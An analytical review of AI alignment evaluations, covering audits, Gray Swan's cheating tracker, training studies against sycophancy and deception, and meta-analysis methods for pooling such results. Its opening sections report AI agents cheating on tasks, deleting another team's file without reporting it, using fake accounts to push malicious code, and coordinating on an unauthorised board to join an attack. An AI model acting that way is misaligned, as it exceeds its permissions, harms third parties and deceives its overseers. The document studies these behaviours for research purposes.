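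Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions the simulation. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test was responsible. A falling audit score could also result from either.

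Audits of one model at a time may also miss what agents do in groups. For example, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 700 OpenAI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board and then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### Gray Swan counts cheating

The security startup Gray Swan reports narrower behaviours separately in its public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched in December 2026. The tracker's score for *reward hacking* is the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data, which makes it harder for developers to train against them.

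OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates are easier to interpret than a misalignment score because they measure only the share of runs in which the agent cheated, without mixing in sycophancy or help with misuse.

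Even this measure covers several behaviours. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion. The average also doesn't show which scenarios the cheating happens in, so the 4.1% for the two Claude models could come almost entirely from one scenario or be spread thinly over all 25.

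Other tests of "cheating" measure something else. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in AISI's July study cheated on cybersecurity tasks. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. It treated its results as lower bounds because its automated monitor could miss cases. Comparing those results with Gray Swan's wouldn't show whether cheating had become less common between July and December.

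In news coverage of the tracker, Cawley (2026) draws a broader conclusion in the headline, which treats cheating on minor tasks as a sign of worse trouble when more is at stake. Research that Anthropic published in August 2026 gives this claim some support. According to InternetUA, it showed that models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But Gray Swan's score comes from ordinary tasks, so checking the claim for these 20 models would require testing them in high-stakes scenarios too.

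## Training methods reported to reduce sycophancy and deception

Researchers who test a model before and after training can be fairly sure that the training changed its scores, but they can still describe the change too broadly. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents invent training methods against ten kinds of misbehaviour, including sycophancy and deception. They report that the best methods reduced all ten and generalised to an unseen benchmark, behavioural audits and larger models. This comes close to the claim that a technique reduces sycophancy across models.

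### How the agents searched

For each kind of misbehaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, write up a method, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings so they could build on each other's work. They weren't allowed to train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.

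Chen and colleagues checked the trained models in four ways:

- Three to five benchmarks produced the score that the agents tried to raise. The agents knew which benchmarks these were but never saw the test questions.
- One held-out benchmark, which the agents didn't know about, tested whether the improvement carried over.
- Tests of academic knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics and instruction-following disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model.
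- Petri, Anthropic's public audit tool, tested the chosen method in new scenarios.

They also tested the chosen methods on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They gave these already-trained models the same extra training, which shows whether the methods work on other models.

The top-ranked method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. But for the audits and the larger models, the researchers chose the method with the best held-out result from several leading ones. They did not use Petri to make that choice, so it is a less biased test of the methods they picked.

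### The share of the gap that a method closes

Benchmarks start from different baselines, so Chen and colleagues converted each result into a *closed fraction*:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score, and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 closes 0.3/0.4, or 75%, of the gap between them, while one that improves by the same amount from 0.2 to 0.5 closes only 37.5%. If training lowers the score, the fraction closed is negative.

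The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method's fractions are 0.9, 0.9 and 0, the ordinary average is 0.6 but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't get a good score by fixing two behaviours and ignoring the third.

This score improves on the averages in earlier sections. If T halves caving and leaves flattery unchanged, the closed fractions are 0.5 and 0, so T scores 0. But any score above zero can still come from very unequal fractions.

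### Sycophancy, where the named behaviour improved least

Chen and colleagues define sycophancy as giving in to a user's stated belief instead of saying what is true. The best of 221 methods closed 26% of the gap on the two-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-2B.

The three benchmarks behind that figure cover more than the definition does. The first is the "answer" part of SycophancyEval, which includes the user's mistaken belief in a factual question. The second is the "feedback" part, which tests whether a model's opinion of a piece of work depends on whether the user likes it, and is similar to the story test from the first section. The third uses the Reddit posts from ELEPHANT.

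Chen and colleagues give separate results for feedback and ELEPHANT, but not for answer, in an experiment that restricted which kinds of training the agents could use. The answer result can be calculated from the other numbers. For the best method, the geometric mean of the three closed fractions is 0.264, so the answer fraction is 0.264³ / (0.677 × 0.333), or about 0.08.

| Training the agents could use | Feedback | ELEPHANT | Answers (implied) | Geometric mean |
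|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating public datasets | 41.0% | 1.5% | about 4% | 6.0% |
| Imitating any permitted data | 37.0% | 1.1% | about 2% | 4.5% |
| The same, plus learning from a frozen copy of the model | 61.9% | 12.9% | about 8% | 18.7% |
| No restriction | 67.7% | 33.3% | about 8% | 26.4% |

The benchmark that best fits the definition of sycophancy improved least. A reader who applied the headline figure to that definition would conclude that the training removed about a quarter of the model's caving, but it probably removed closer to a twelfth.

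The restricted runs also show that results on one kind of sycophancy can be a poor guide to results on another. Imitating public datasets closed 41% of the gap on feedback but almost none of the gap on ELEPHANT. Each row comes from a single run on one small model, so the smaller differences may be noise, but noise is unlikely to explain a difference this large.

The held-out benchmark, part of SYCON-Bench, tests whether a model goes along with false premises when a user keeps pushing over several turns. The trained model did better than the untrained one, as did a four-billion-parameter version. These gains, which Chen and colleagues show in a bar chart without giving the numbers, are evidence that resistance to pushback carried over to new questions. The agents also optimised to reduce one kind of flattery, biased feedback, but no held-out benchmark checked whether that improvement carried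 over. Praise for the user's own talents or character remains untested.

A higher benchmark score didn't always mean better behaviour in the audit. In another run, agents could only try methods that a judge model rated as surprising. Their best method closed 34% of the gap, compared with 23% for the ordinary search after a similar number of attempts. But it did worse than the ordinary method in the Petri audit, and barely better than the untrained model.

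### Deception, as pressure to misstate a fact

For deception, the best of 163 methods closed 82% of the gap on Gemma-2-2B, another two-billion-parameter model. Chen and colleagues define deception as stating, under pressure, something the model privately knows to be false. The agents optimised three benchmarks, all parts of MASK, which compares a model's answers with and without pressure. A quirk in how MASK establishes what a model believes could affect all three, so the geometric mean gives less protection here than for sycophancy.

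The winning method trains the model on pairs of prompts that are identical except that one contains a true statement and the other a false one. If the prompt gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, the model should continue normally, but if it gives Sydney, the model should correct the mistake first. The statements came from short lists of capitals, chemical symbols, currencies, languages and continents. It is impressive that such simple material worked on MASK, but this result gives little reason to expect that an AI agent would stop claiming to have finished work it hadn't done.

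Chen and colleagues point out that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different mechanisms, and that a fix for one need not work for the other. They deliberately chose held-out benchmarks that test the same mechanism as the training benchmarks. This is a sensible way to check whether a method has merely memorised one kind of question, but success on the held-out benchmark, DeceptionBench, can't support a claim about deception in general.

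The deception training may have more in common with some sycophancy training than their names suggest. In one example from the method's write-up, a user pressures the model by saying, "I'll tip you $200 to tell me what I want to hear." A model that then gives the wrong capital has lied by MASK's definition, but most people would also call it sycophantic. This is the jangle fallacy, where different names hide similar measures. Refusing to misstate a capital for a tip is probably closer to refusing to agree with a user who has it wrong than either is to giving honest feedback on a poem.

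The improvement was smaller in the Petri audit, where the average dishonesty score over 100 three-turn conversations fell from 7.5 to 5.7 on a scale where 1 is best. That closes 28% of the gap to the best score, (7.5 − 5.7) / (7.5 − 1), compared with 82% on MASK. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, since Petri's judge scored the worst moment in each conversation, but the 28% deserves more weight as evidence of how the model behaves outside the MASK benchmark.

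Methods in the middle of the leaderboard did as well as the winner in the audit. One near the median scored 5.4, indistinguishable from the winner's 5.7, so the agents' later progress on MASK had no visible effect on audit scores. A method near the bottom scored 8.1, significantly worse than no training, even though it had improved on all three parts of MASK.

### Optimising a single benchmark

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the agents needed several benchmarks. They did this for prompt injection and jailbreaks, not for sycophancy or deception.

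In the prompt injection experiment, agents optimised for only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. Their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On two other prompt injection benchmarks, the same method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened it by 11.9% on the other. Chen and colleagues conclude that the method had learned the surface features of Open Prompt Injection.

One result in the chart complicates this conclusion. The method closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, which the agents had never optimised for either. InjecAgent is the main study's held-out benchmark for prompt injection, so a researcher who checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the method generalised very well. The main study used just one held-out benchmark for each failure. The audits help to make up for this, but success on one held-out benchmark is weaker evidence of generalisation than it sounds.

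In the jailbreak experiment, three teams each optimised a different benchmark. The median agent's best method closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. Each team's winner was also scored on three tests the team hadn't optimised, and its average score on them changed by at most 0.03. Those tests were the other two jailbreak benchmarks and a measure of willingness to answer harmless requests, so the average mixes two behaviours. Only one of the three scores rose for each winner, so none improved on both of the other jailbreak benchmarks.

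On a single benchmark, the agents could also score higher by making the model refuse more. On HarmBench, methods that failed a check for refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed. A sycophancy benchmark that counts only agreement with mistaken users has the same weakness, because a model can score well by contradicting every user.

### Side effects and larger models

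The capability checks in the main study ruled out severe damage but could miss smaller losses. Instruction-following fell for all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, including the one for deception. Because the check used only 200 test prompts, a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points before the check rejected it.

In a separate experiment, agents spent a week training the model GLM-4-32B to improve on ten behaviours at once. This time they optimised the Petri score itself. The best method that passed all the checks closed 22.9% of the gap for deception and 16.7% for a category called "sycophancy or delusion". Another method closed 48.6% and 64.5%, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused more harmless requests.

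Comparing these results with the 82% and 26% from the small models does not show that deception is harder to fix in larger ones, because the measures are different and the larger model had to improve on everything at once. Petri was also no longer an independent check, because the agents were optimising for it.

In the same study, Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, closing 65% of the gap on a Petri audit of ten behaviours. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, had closed 72%. This shows that the approach isn't limited to tiny models. But Sonnet 5 used that audit to choose the best of more than 50 attempts, and the overall percentage doesn't show how much sycophancy or deception changed.

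### One narrow test, five models

Some studies make narrower claims and support them with better evidence. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a model avoids a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when the user has suggested that answer. The method records the model's response to the question alone, then trains the model to give the same response when the user's suggestion is added. The researchers trained on three question sets and tested on a fourth, MMLU.

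They compared this with a version that makes the model's internal activity, rather than its replies, consistent, and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one reply over another. The table shows how often two of their five models avoided the suggested answer.

| Training | Gemma 2 2B | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9% | 86.0% |
| Consistent replies | 61.7% | 89.2% |
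| Consistent internal activity | 64.0% | 86.7% |
| DPO | 72.0% | 73.0% |

Irpan and colleagues found that training for consistent replies helped all five models. The gain was 12.8 percentage points for Gemma and 3.2 for Gemini, but the training closed a similar fraction of the gap for each, 25% and 23%. This is good evidence that the method makes Google's models less likely to adopt a suggested answer. The study didn't test pushback after an answer, or praise.

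DPO was the best method for the smallest model but made Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most capable of the five, considerably worse. Its average effect over the five models is an improvement of about 4 points, so reporting only the average "across models" would hide the damage to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Transfer between types and datasets

*Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (Beigi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether training against one kind of sycophancy reduces another. The two kinds are giving up a correct answer after an objection and accepting a mistake in the user's question. The training method, SMART, rewards a model for reasoning steps that bring it closer to the correct answer. The table shows how often LLaMA2-7B answered correctly.

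| Test | Training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Objection after the answer | None | 12.4% |
| | Objections | 51.6% |
| | Mistakes in the question | 31.6% |
| Objection in different words | Objections | 38.9% |
| Mistake in the question | None | 6.8% |
| | Mistakes in the question | 48.4% |
| | Objections | 35.2% |
| | Mistakes in the question, from another dataset | 24.5% |

(The 48.4% may be a misprint. Beigi and colleagues also report the gain as 31.6 points, which would make it 38.4%.)

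Training against one behaviour clearly helped with the other, which is some of the best evidence that the two share a tendency, though both tests concern factual errors. The improvement was smaller than when the training matched the test, and slightly rewording the objection lowered the score from 51.6% to 38.9%.

The dataset mattered at least as much as the type of sycophancy. On questions that contained a mistake, the model did better after training on objections than after training on the same type of mistake from a different dataset. A reviewer who pooled results by type would have assumed that training on the same type worked better. However, the datasets may differ in quality, and Beigi and colleagues ran these transfer tests on only one model.

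### Agreement without praise

O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Bad Neurons*, tried to fix sycophancy by training only the roughly 3% of neurons in certain layers that best predicted it. Their training questions contained a user's false belief. They then ran several sycophancy tests on Gemma-2-2B. On all the tests in the table, higher scores mean more sycophancy.

| Test | Before | After |
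|---|---|---|
| Prefers the user's view on language-technology research | 91.3% | 50.0% |
| Prefers the user's view on philosophy | 90.4% | 50.2% |
| Prefers the user's view on politics | 50.2% | 79.6% |
| Mirrors the user's position | 4.39 | 2.68 |
| Takes the user's side against a friend | −0.28 | 0.23 |
| Favours an idea because it is the user's | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Accepts delusional statements | 2.90 | 3.30 |
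| Chooses the sycophantic reply to open-ended prompts | 37.0% | 37.0% |

The method worked very well on research questions and reduced mirroring. It didn't help with open-ended prompts, and the model became slightly more accepting of delusions. The smaller changes may be due to chance.

The rise on politics conflicts with O'Brien and colleagues' claim that their method matches or beats earlier ones on that test. They may have swapped the politics and philosophy columns for their own method. A rival method in the same table scored 49.1% on politics and 79.7% on philosophy, almost exactly the same as theirs with the columns reversed. If the columns were swapped, their method left politics unchanged and reduced agreement on philosophy by about 11 points. Either way, only some of the results show a reduction in sycophancy.

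Even the fall to 50% on research questions is ambiguous, because a model choosing between two replies should score about 50% whether it ignores the user's opinion or chooses at random.

Work on models' internal activity suggests one reason for such uneven results. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025) found that they could steer sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise separately by adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes a reply. A method that reduces sycophantic agreement may therefore leave sycophantic praise unchanged.

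Ordinary training may not always affect sycophancy in feedback and answers separately. The best method for reducing sycophancy in Chen and colleagues' study used steering to create a less sycophantic version of the model, then trained the original to imitate it. The trained model became less sycophantic in both feedback and answers, though by very different amounts.

### Less sycophantic or more stubborn

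A model can also become less sycophantic by refusing to change its answers at all. Beigi and colleagues tested for this by giving models the correct answer after a mistake. Models trained on an older set of anti-sycophancy examples accepted 27% to 47% of these corrections. Models trained with SMART accepted 65% to 80%, so SMART's lower sycophancy is much less likely to come from a general refusal to change answers.

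Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy is hard to separate from the useful ability to revise an answer in light of new information, because it is partly an excessive form of that ability. They removed a tiny set of a model's weights that supported sycophancy. Sycophancy also fell in conditions they hadn't used to choose the weights, including new wording and a new dataset, and the model kept most of its other abilities. This is a successful, general fix by the usual standards, but the model also became less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources.

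Instructions against sycophancy had a similar side effect. When Shapira and colleagues gave models system prompts that warned only against deferring to the user, the models also became less likely to accept information from experts, textbooks and tool results.

The same pattern appears between unmodified models. Claude Opus 5 adopted an answer suggested by the user 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%, which makes Opus look far less sycophantic. When the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy, Opus adopted it 27% of the time and Sonnet 98%. Half of those suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had initially got wrong.

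## How to summarise results that share only a label

Suppose a reviewer collects a dozen studies in which some training technique, T, lowered a score called "sycophancy". The reviewer would like to write that T reduces sycophancy across models. That conclusion follows from the studies only if four premises are true:

1. Each study compares models that had T with otherwise similar models that didn't.
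2. The studies' measures capture the same behaviour.
3. The scores changed because the behaviour changed, and not because of the answer format, the judge model or the models' awareness of being tested.
4. The models and conditions in the studies represent the ones that the claim covers.

If one of these is false, the reviewer can usually still make a narrower claim.

### What each premise needs

The best evidence that T caused the difference comes from giving two copies of one model the same amount of extra training, with only one copy getting T. Both copies need the extra training because even ordinary fine-tuning can change sycophancy scores a lot, as Yang and colleagues found. Comparing a developer's new model with its predecessor gives much weaker evidence, because the developer will have changed many other things too. That comparison supports only the claim that a model trained with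 T scored lower than one trained without it.

To show that two measures capture the same behaviour, researchers can train models on one and test them on the other, as Beigi and colleagues did with objections and mistaken questions. Matching definitions also help, but a shared label isn't enough, since *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports weak correlations between many safety benchmarks with the same label. If the measures capture different behaviours, the reviewer can still write that T reduces caving and that T reduces flattery, and gives up only the prediction that T will work on a third, untested behaviour.

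A score can also change without the behaviour changing. Suppose T makes replies shorter and drier, and the judge model tends to score warmth as flattery. The flattery score will fall even if the model still tells users that their weak stories are ready to publish. Researchers can check for this by asking people to rate replies from both copies without knowing which is which, and by repeating the test in another format. They should also check whether T made the model better at recognising tests, as OpenAI's anti-scheming training did. If these checks fail, researchers can claim only that T lowers the score this judge gives on this test. This is worse than finding that two measures differ, because it leaves no claim about behaviour.

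"Across models" is the hardest part of the claim to support, because nobody can draw a random sample from all present and future models. It is more plausible when the results cover several developers, small and large models, and both consumer apps and APIs. Testing four sizes of one model family adds much less support. Varied test conditions also help, since a model that resists one polite objection may give in to the tenth. Without this variety, the claim should name the models and conditions tested.

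### When every measure improves

The reviewer could reply that the differences between the measures are a strength. If T lowers caving, flattery and agreement with users' opinions in tests by different research groups, a quirk of one test can't explain all the results. The simplest explanation would be that T has a general effect.

This argument is good if the tests could go wrong only independently of each other. Suppose each of six tests has a 20% chance of improving for a reason unrelated to sycophancy. If those reasons are independent, the chance that all six improve for such reasons is 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. But if one judge model scores all six tests, and the only such reason is that it gives higher scores to T's drier style, the chance is still 20%, and the six tests are hardly better evidence than one.

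The argument also holds only if every result is reported, including the bad ones. If T had no effect and each test were equally likely to improve or worsen by chance, about six tests out of twelve would improve. A paper that reported only those six would show perfect agreement.

Simonsohn and colleagues point out that random errors tend to cancel out in a meta-analysis's average, but we have no reason to expect one study's flawed design to cancel out another's flawed statistics. If positive results are easier to publish, different flaws will probably push the published results in the same direction.

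Tests by unconnected groups can still share a flaw. If they all penalise only excessive agreement, T could improve every score by making the model contrary, which is a general but unwanted effect. Tests that also include users who are right and stories that are good would reveal the problem.

Even when the argument succeeds, it supports a claim about the direction of an effect, not its size. The best sycophancy method in Chen and colleagues' study improved results on all three benchmarks it was optimised for, but by very different amounts.

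### Pooling within one behaviour

Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes reviews of health research, lists its standards for combining studies in *Synthesizing the results of included studies*. Reviewers may do a meta-analysis only if the participants, treatments, comparisons and outcomes are similar enough to give a clinically meaningful answer. The studies may differ somewhat, but reviewers must be clear about the question that all of them address. For T, this would normally mean pooling pushback tests with other pushback tests, and using a random-effects model because even these will differ.

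Another mandatory standard is that higher scores mean the same thing in every study. Suppose one pushback test reports how often models abandon correct answers and another reports how often they keep them. If an intervention lowers the first figure by 20 points and raises the second by 20, it has helped on both tests, but the average change is zero. The reviewer has to reverse one scale before averaging, because converting the results to effect sizes doesn't correct the direction.

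Cochrane recommends the standardised mean difference, which divides a change by a standard deviation, for studies that assess the same outcome in different ways. This method assumes that the standard deviations differ only because the scales do. That assumption is awkward for AI tests, where a reviewer might use the spread between models in place of the spread between patients used in medical trials. The same drop in caving would then count as a larger effect among closely related models than among a more varied set.

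*Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026) generally recommends pooling ratios instead of differences in percentage points, because ratios tend to be more consistent between studies. If T cuts caving from 40% to 20% in one model and from 4% to 2% in another, the drops are 20 and 2 percentage points, but T halves the rate in both. The ratio also depends on which outcome the reviewer counts. The share of correct answers that the models keep rises from 60% to 80% and from 96% to 98%, which gives ratios of 1.33 and 1.02 instead of 0.5 in both.

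Some studies might report the percentage of flattering replies and others an average flattery rating. Deeks and colleagues give a formula for putting such results on one scale:

effect size = (√3 / π) × ln(odds ratio)

If T cuts flattering replies from 40% to 20%, the odds of a flattering reply fall from 0.67 to 0.25, which gives an odds ratio of 0.375 and an effect size of −0.54. The formula assumes that the underlying ratings follow a roughly bell-shaped curve with the same spread in both groups. It is meant for one outcome that researchers have reported in two ways, so it can't make a measure of caving comparable with a measure of flattery.

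### Counting studies

When reviewers can't average results, they often count them. *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024) illustrates the options with invented data on whether women are more satisfied with maternity care led by midwives. Twelve studies measured satisfaction with care during labour and birth, but in different ways. For example, some asked about the whole experience, and one asked whether staff encouraged questions.

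Women were more satisfied with midwife-led care in nine of the twelve studies, but only three of those nine results were statistically significant. A reviewer could therefore summarise the same data as "nine of twelve studies favoured midwives" or "only three of twelve studies found a benefit".

McKenzie and Brennan call it unacceptable to judge whether an effect exists by counting statistically significant results, because this treats a study too small to detect the effect reliably as evidence against it. Suppose an intervention works, but each study has only a 30% chance of producing a significant result. The chance that most studies are significant is about 5% with ten studies and under 1% with fifty, so a reviewer with more studies is more likely to reach the wrong conclusion. Yet about nine in ten of these studies would find a change in the right direction.

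Counting how many studies favour each side is acceptable, though it ignores the size of the effects and the studies. A sign test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven. For nine against three, that probability is about 15%, so the count is only weak evidence for midwives. Each study should contribute one result. Otherwise, a paper that ran eight benchmarks on four models would count 32 times.

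Reviewers can also combine p-values, but this only tests whether at least one study has an effect. Suppose three tests of T have one-sided p-values of 0.0001, 0.6 and 0.7. Fisher's method, which adds up their logarithms, gives a combined p-value of about 0.003, even though two of the three tests gave no evidence of an effect.

None of these methods solves the problem that results with the same label can measure different things. McKenzie and Brennan say that objections to pooling very diverse studies apply equally to the alternatives. They also warn that a reviewer who calls the studies too different to combine but then writes that "most studies" found an improvement has combined them anyway.

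### Tables, harvest plots and SWiM

A well-organised table can show patterns that a count would miss. McKenzie and Brennan sort the midwife studies by risk of bias. The three most trustworthy studies have odds ratios of 1.21, 0.90 and 1.02, where 1 means no difference, and the three least trustworthy have 1.58, 1.80 and 2.27. Much of the apparent benefit may therefore come from the less trustworthy studies. A table of results for T could group the studies by behaviour and list the most reliable ones first within each group.

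A harvest plot shows similar information as a picture. Each study is a bar in a column for "better", "no change" or "worse", and the height of the bar can show the study's quality. If each behaviour has its own row, an empty row for praise would show that nobody had tested T on praise. Hanfstingl and colleagues value harvest plots partly for revealing such gaps. The original harvest plots sorted studies by statistical significance, which has the same flaw as counting significant results, so McKenzie and Brennan recommend sorting by direction of effect.

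Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, offer a nine-item checklist for reporting reviews of this kind. They estimate that 32% of systematic reviews of health interventions do no meta-analysis, often without explaining how the reviewers reached their conclusions. The checklist asks reviewers to report:

- how they grouped the studies, why, and whether they changed the groups later
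- what common metric they used
- how they combined the results
- how they chose which results to emphasise
- how they examined differences between results
- how they judged the certainty of the findings
- how they presented the data
- what they found for each comparison, and from which studies
- what the limitations are

The item on grouping would be especially useful for research on sycophancy. A reviewer who sees that T failed on flattery could then decide that flattery isn't sycophancy, which would make the remaining results look much better. SWiM would let readers know that the groups had changed, but it wouldn't prevent the change.

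### Combining support for a hypothesis

Reviewers can avoid a common scale by combining the evidence for a hypothesis instead of effect sizes. As van Wonderen, Zondervan-Zwijnenburg and Klugkist (2024) explain in *Bayesian evidence synthesis as a flexible alternative to meta-analysis*, the analyst first words the hypothesis to suit each study, for example "T lowers the caving rate" in one and "T raises the average firmness rating" in another.

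For each study, the analyst calculates a Bayes factor, which measures how much better the hypothesis predicts the data than a rival hypothesis does. The analyst then multiplies the Bayes factors to get the combined support. If three studies have Bayes factors of 4, 3 and 0.5, the product is 6. If the two hypotheses seemed equally likely before the studies, the first now has a probability of 6/7, or 86%.

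Van Wonderen and colleagues say that multiplying Bayes factors is meaningful only if the studies are independent and test the same underlying effect, so the analyst still has to decide whether studies of caving and flattery do. The method also doesn't estimate the size of the effect. If two studies favour opposite hypotheses by nine to one, their Bayes factors multiply to 1, the same result as for two studies that favour neither hypothesis. The analyst therefore needs to report the individual results beside the combined one.

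The method can also fail when studies are small. If T has a small effect and every study is too small to detect it, each one may favour "no effect", and adding more such studies strengthens the wrong conclusion. *Combining support for hypotheses over heterogeneous studies with Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Volker and Klugkist, 2023) found in simulations that the method performed adequately only if the studies had enough statistical power. This may matter less in AI research than in psychology, since running another thousand prompts usually costs less than recruiting another thousand people.

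### What benchmark papers should report

A reviewer can use these methods only if the original papers explain what they measured. *Measuring what Matters*, the review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, shows how often they don't:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Papers that defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Contested definitions, among papers that gave one | 47.8% |
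| Benchmarks of something with several parts | 61.2% |
| Papers that gave evidence that the benchmark was valid | 53.4% |
| Papers that compared results using statistical tests or uncertainty estimates | 16.0% |

These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also stops in 2024, before most of the sycophancy and deception benchmarks discussed here appeared. But these limitations don't easily account for the low figure for statistical tests.

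Bean and colleagues recommend that researchers define the phenomenon precisely, say what they have left out, and measure its parts separately. Researchers should also check whether the answer format or automated scoring affects the results. Those who adapt an older benchmark should explain their changes and compare results on the old and new versions. That would help with tests like SycEval, which later researchers have altered while keeping its name.

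Shi and colleagues propose a one-page template for papers on deception benchmarks. Researchers would classify a new benchmark by the same criteria as the 50 existing ones, such as what the model misrepresents and to whom. They would also state whether the benchmark varies the incentive to deceive and whether it separates dishonesty from ignorance.

With this information, few people would average a test of factual errors with a test of lying under pressure. But the template has no fields for the denominator, the number of attempts per prompt or the judge. Two benchmarks could have identical entries even if one counted failed runs and the other counted prompts with any failure. Adding those three fields would make the template much more useful to reviewers.

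### One table and three summaries

Suppose researchers test T on four models, A and B from one developer and C and D from another. They compare each model with a copy that had the same amount of extra training without T. Each test has 1,000 prompts, so differences of up to about 4 percentage points could be due to chance. The table shows how often each invented model misbehaved without T and with it.

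| Model | Drops a correct answer after one objection | Overpraises a mediocre story | Endorses the user's political opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% → 19% | 52% → 50% | 60% → 49% |
| B | 31% → 16% | 47% → 49% | 55% → 46% |
| C | 36% → 17% | 58% → 55% | 51% → 52% |
| D | 22% → 12% | 44% → 45% | 48% → 57% |

The researchers also find that the models accept valid corrections as often as before, and that human ratings of the story feedback support the judge model's scores for both copies.

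The summary "T reduces sycophancy across models, by 6 points on average" is too strong. The average is calculated correctly, but it combines a large drop in caving, almost no change in flattery, and both rises and falls in political agreement. Readers would also expect model D's political answers to have improved, when they got worse.

The summary "Research on whether T reduces sycophancy has produced mixed results" is too weak. It is true of the table as a whole, but it leaves out T's large and consistent effect on caving, so someone who needs a model that sticks to correct answers might ignore a technique that works.

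The table supports this sentence: "In four models from two developers, T roughly halved how often the models dropped a correct answer after one objection, had no clear effect on overpraise, and reduced agreement with users' political opinions in one developer's models but not the other's."

That is too long for a headline. "T halves caving in four models" would fit and is still accurate, as long as the text below gives the other two results. Replacing "caving" with "sycophancy" would make the headline wrong.
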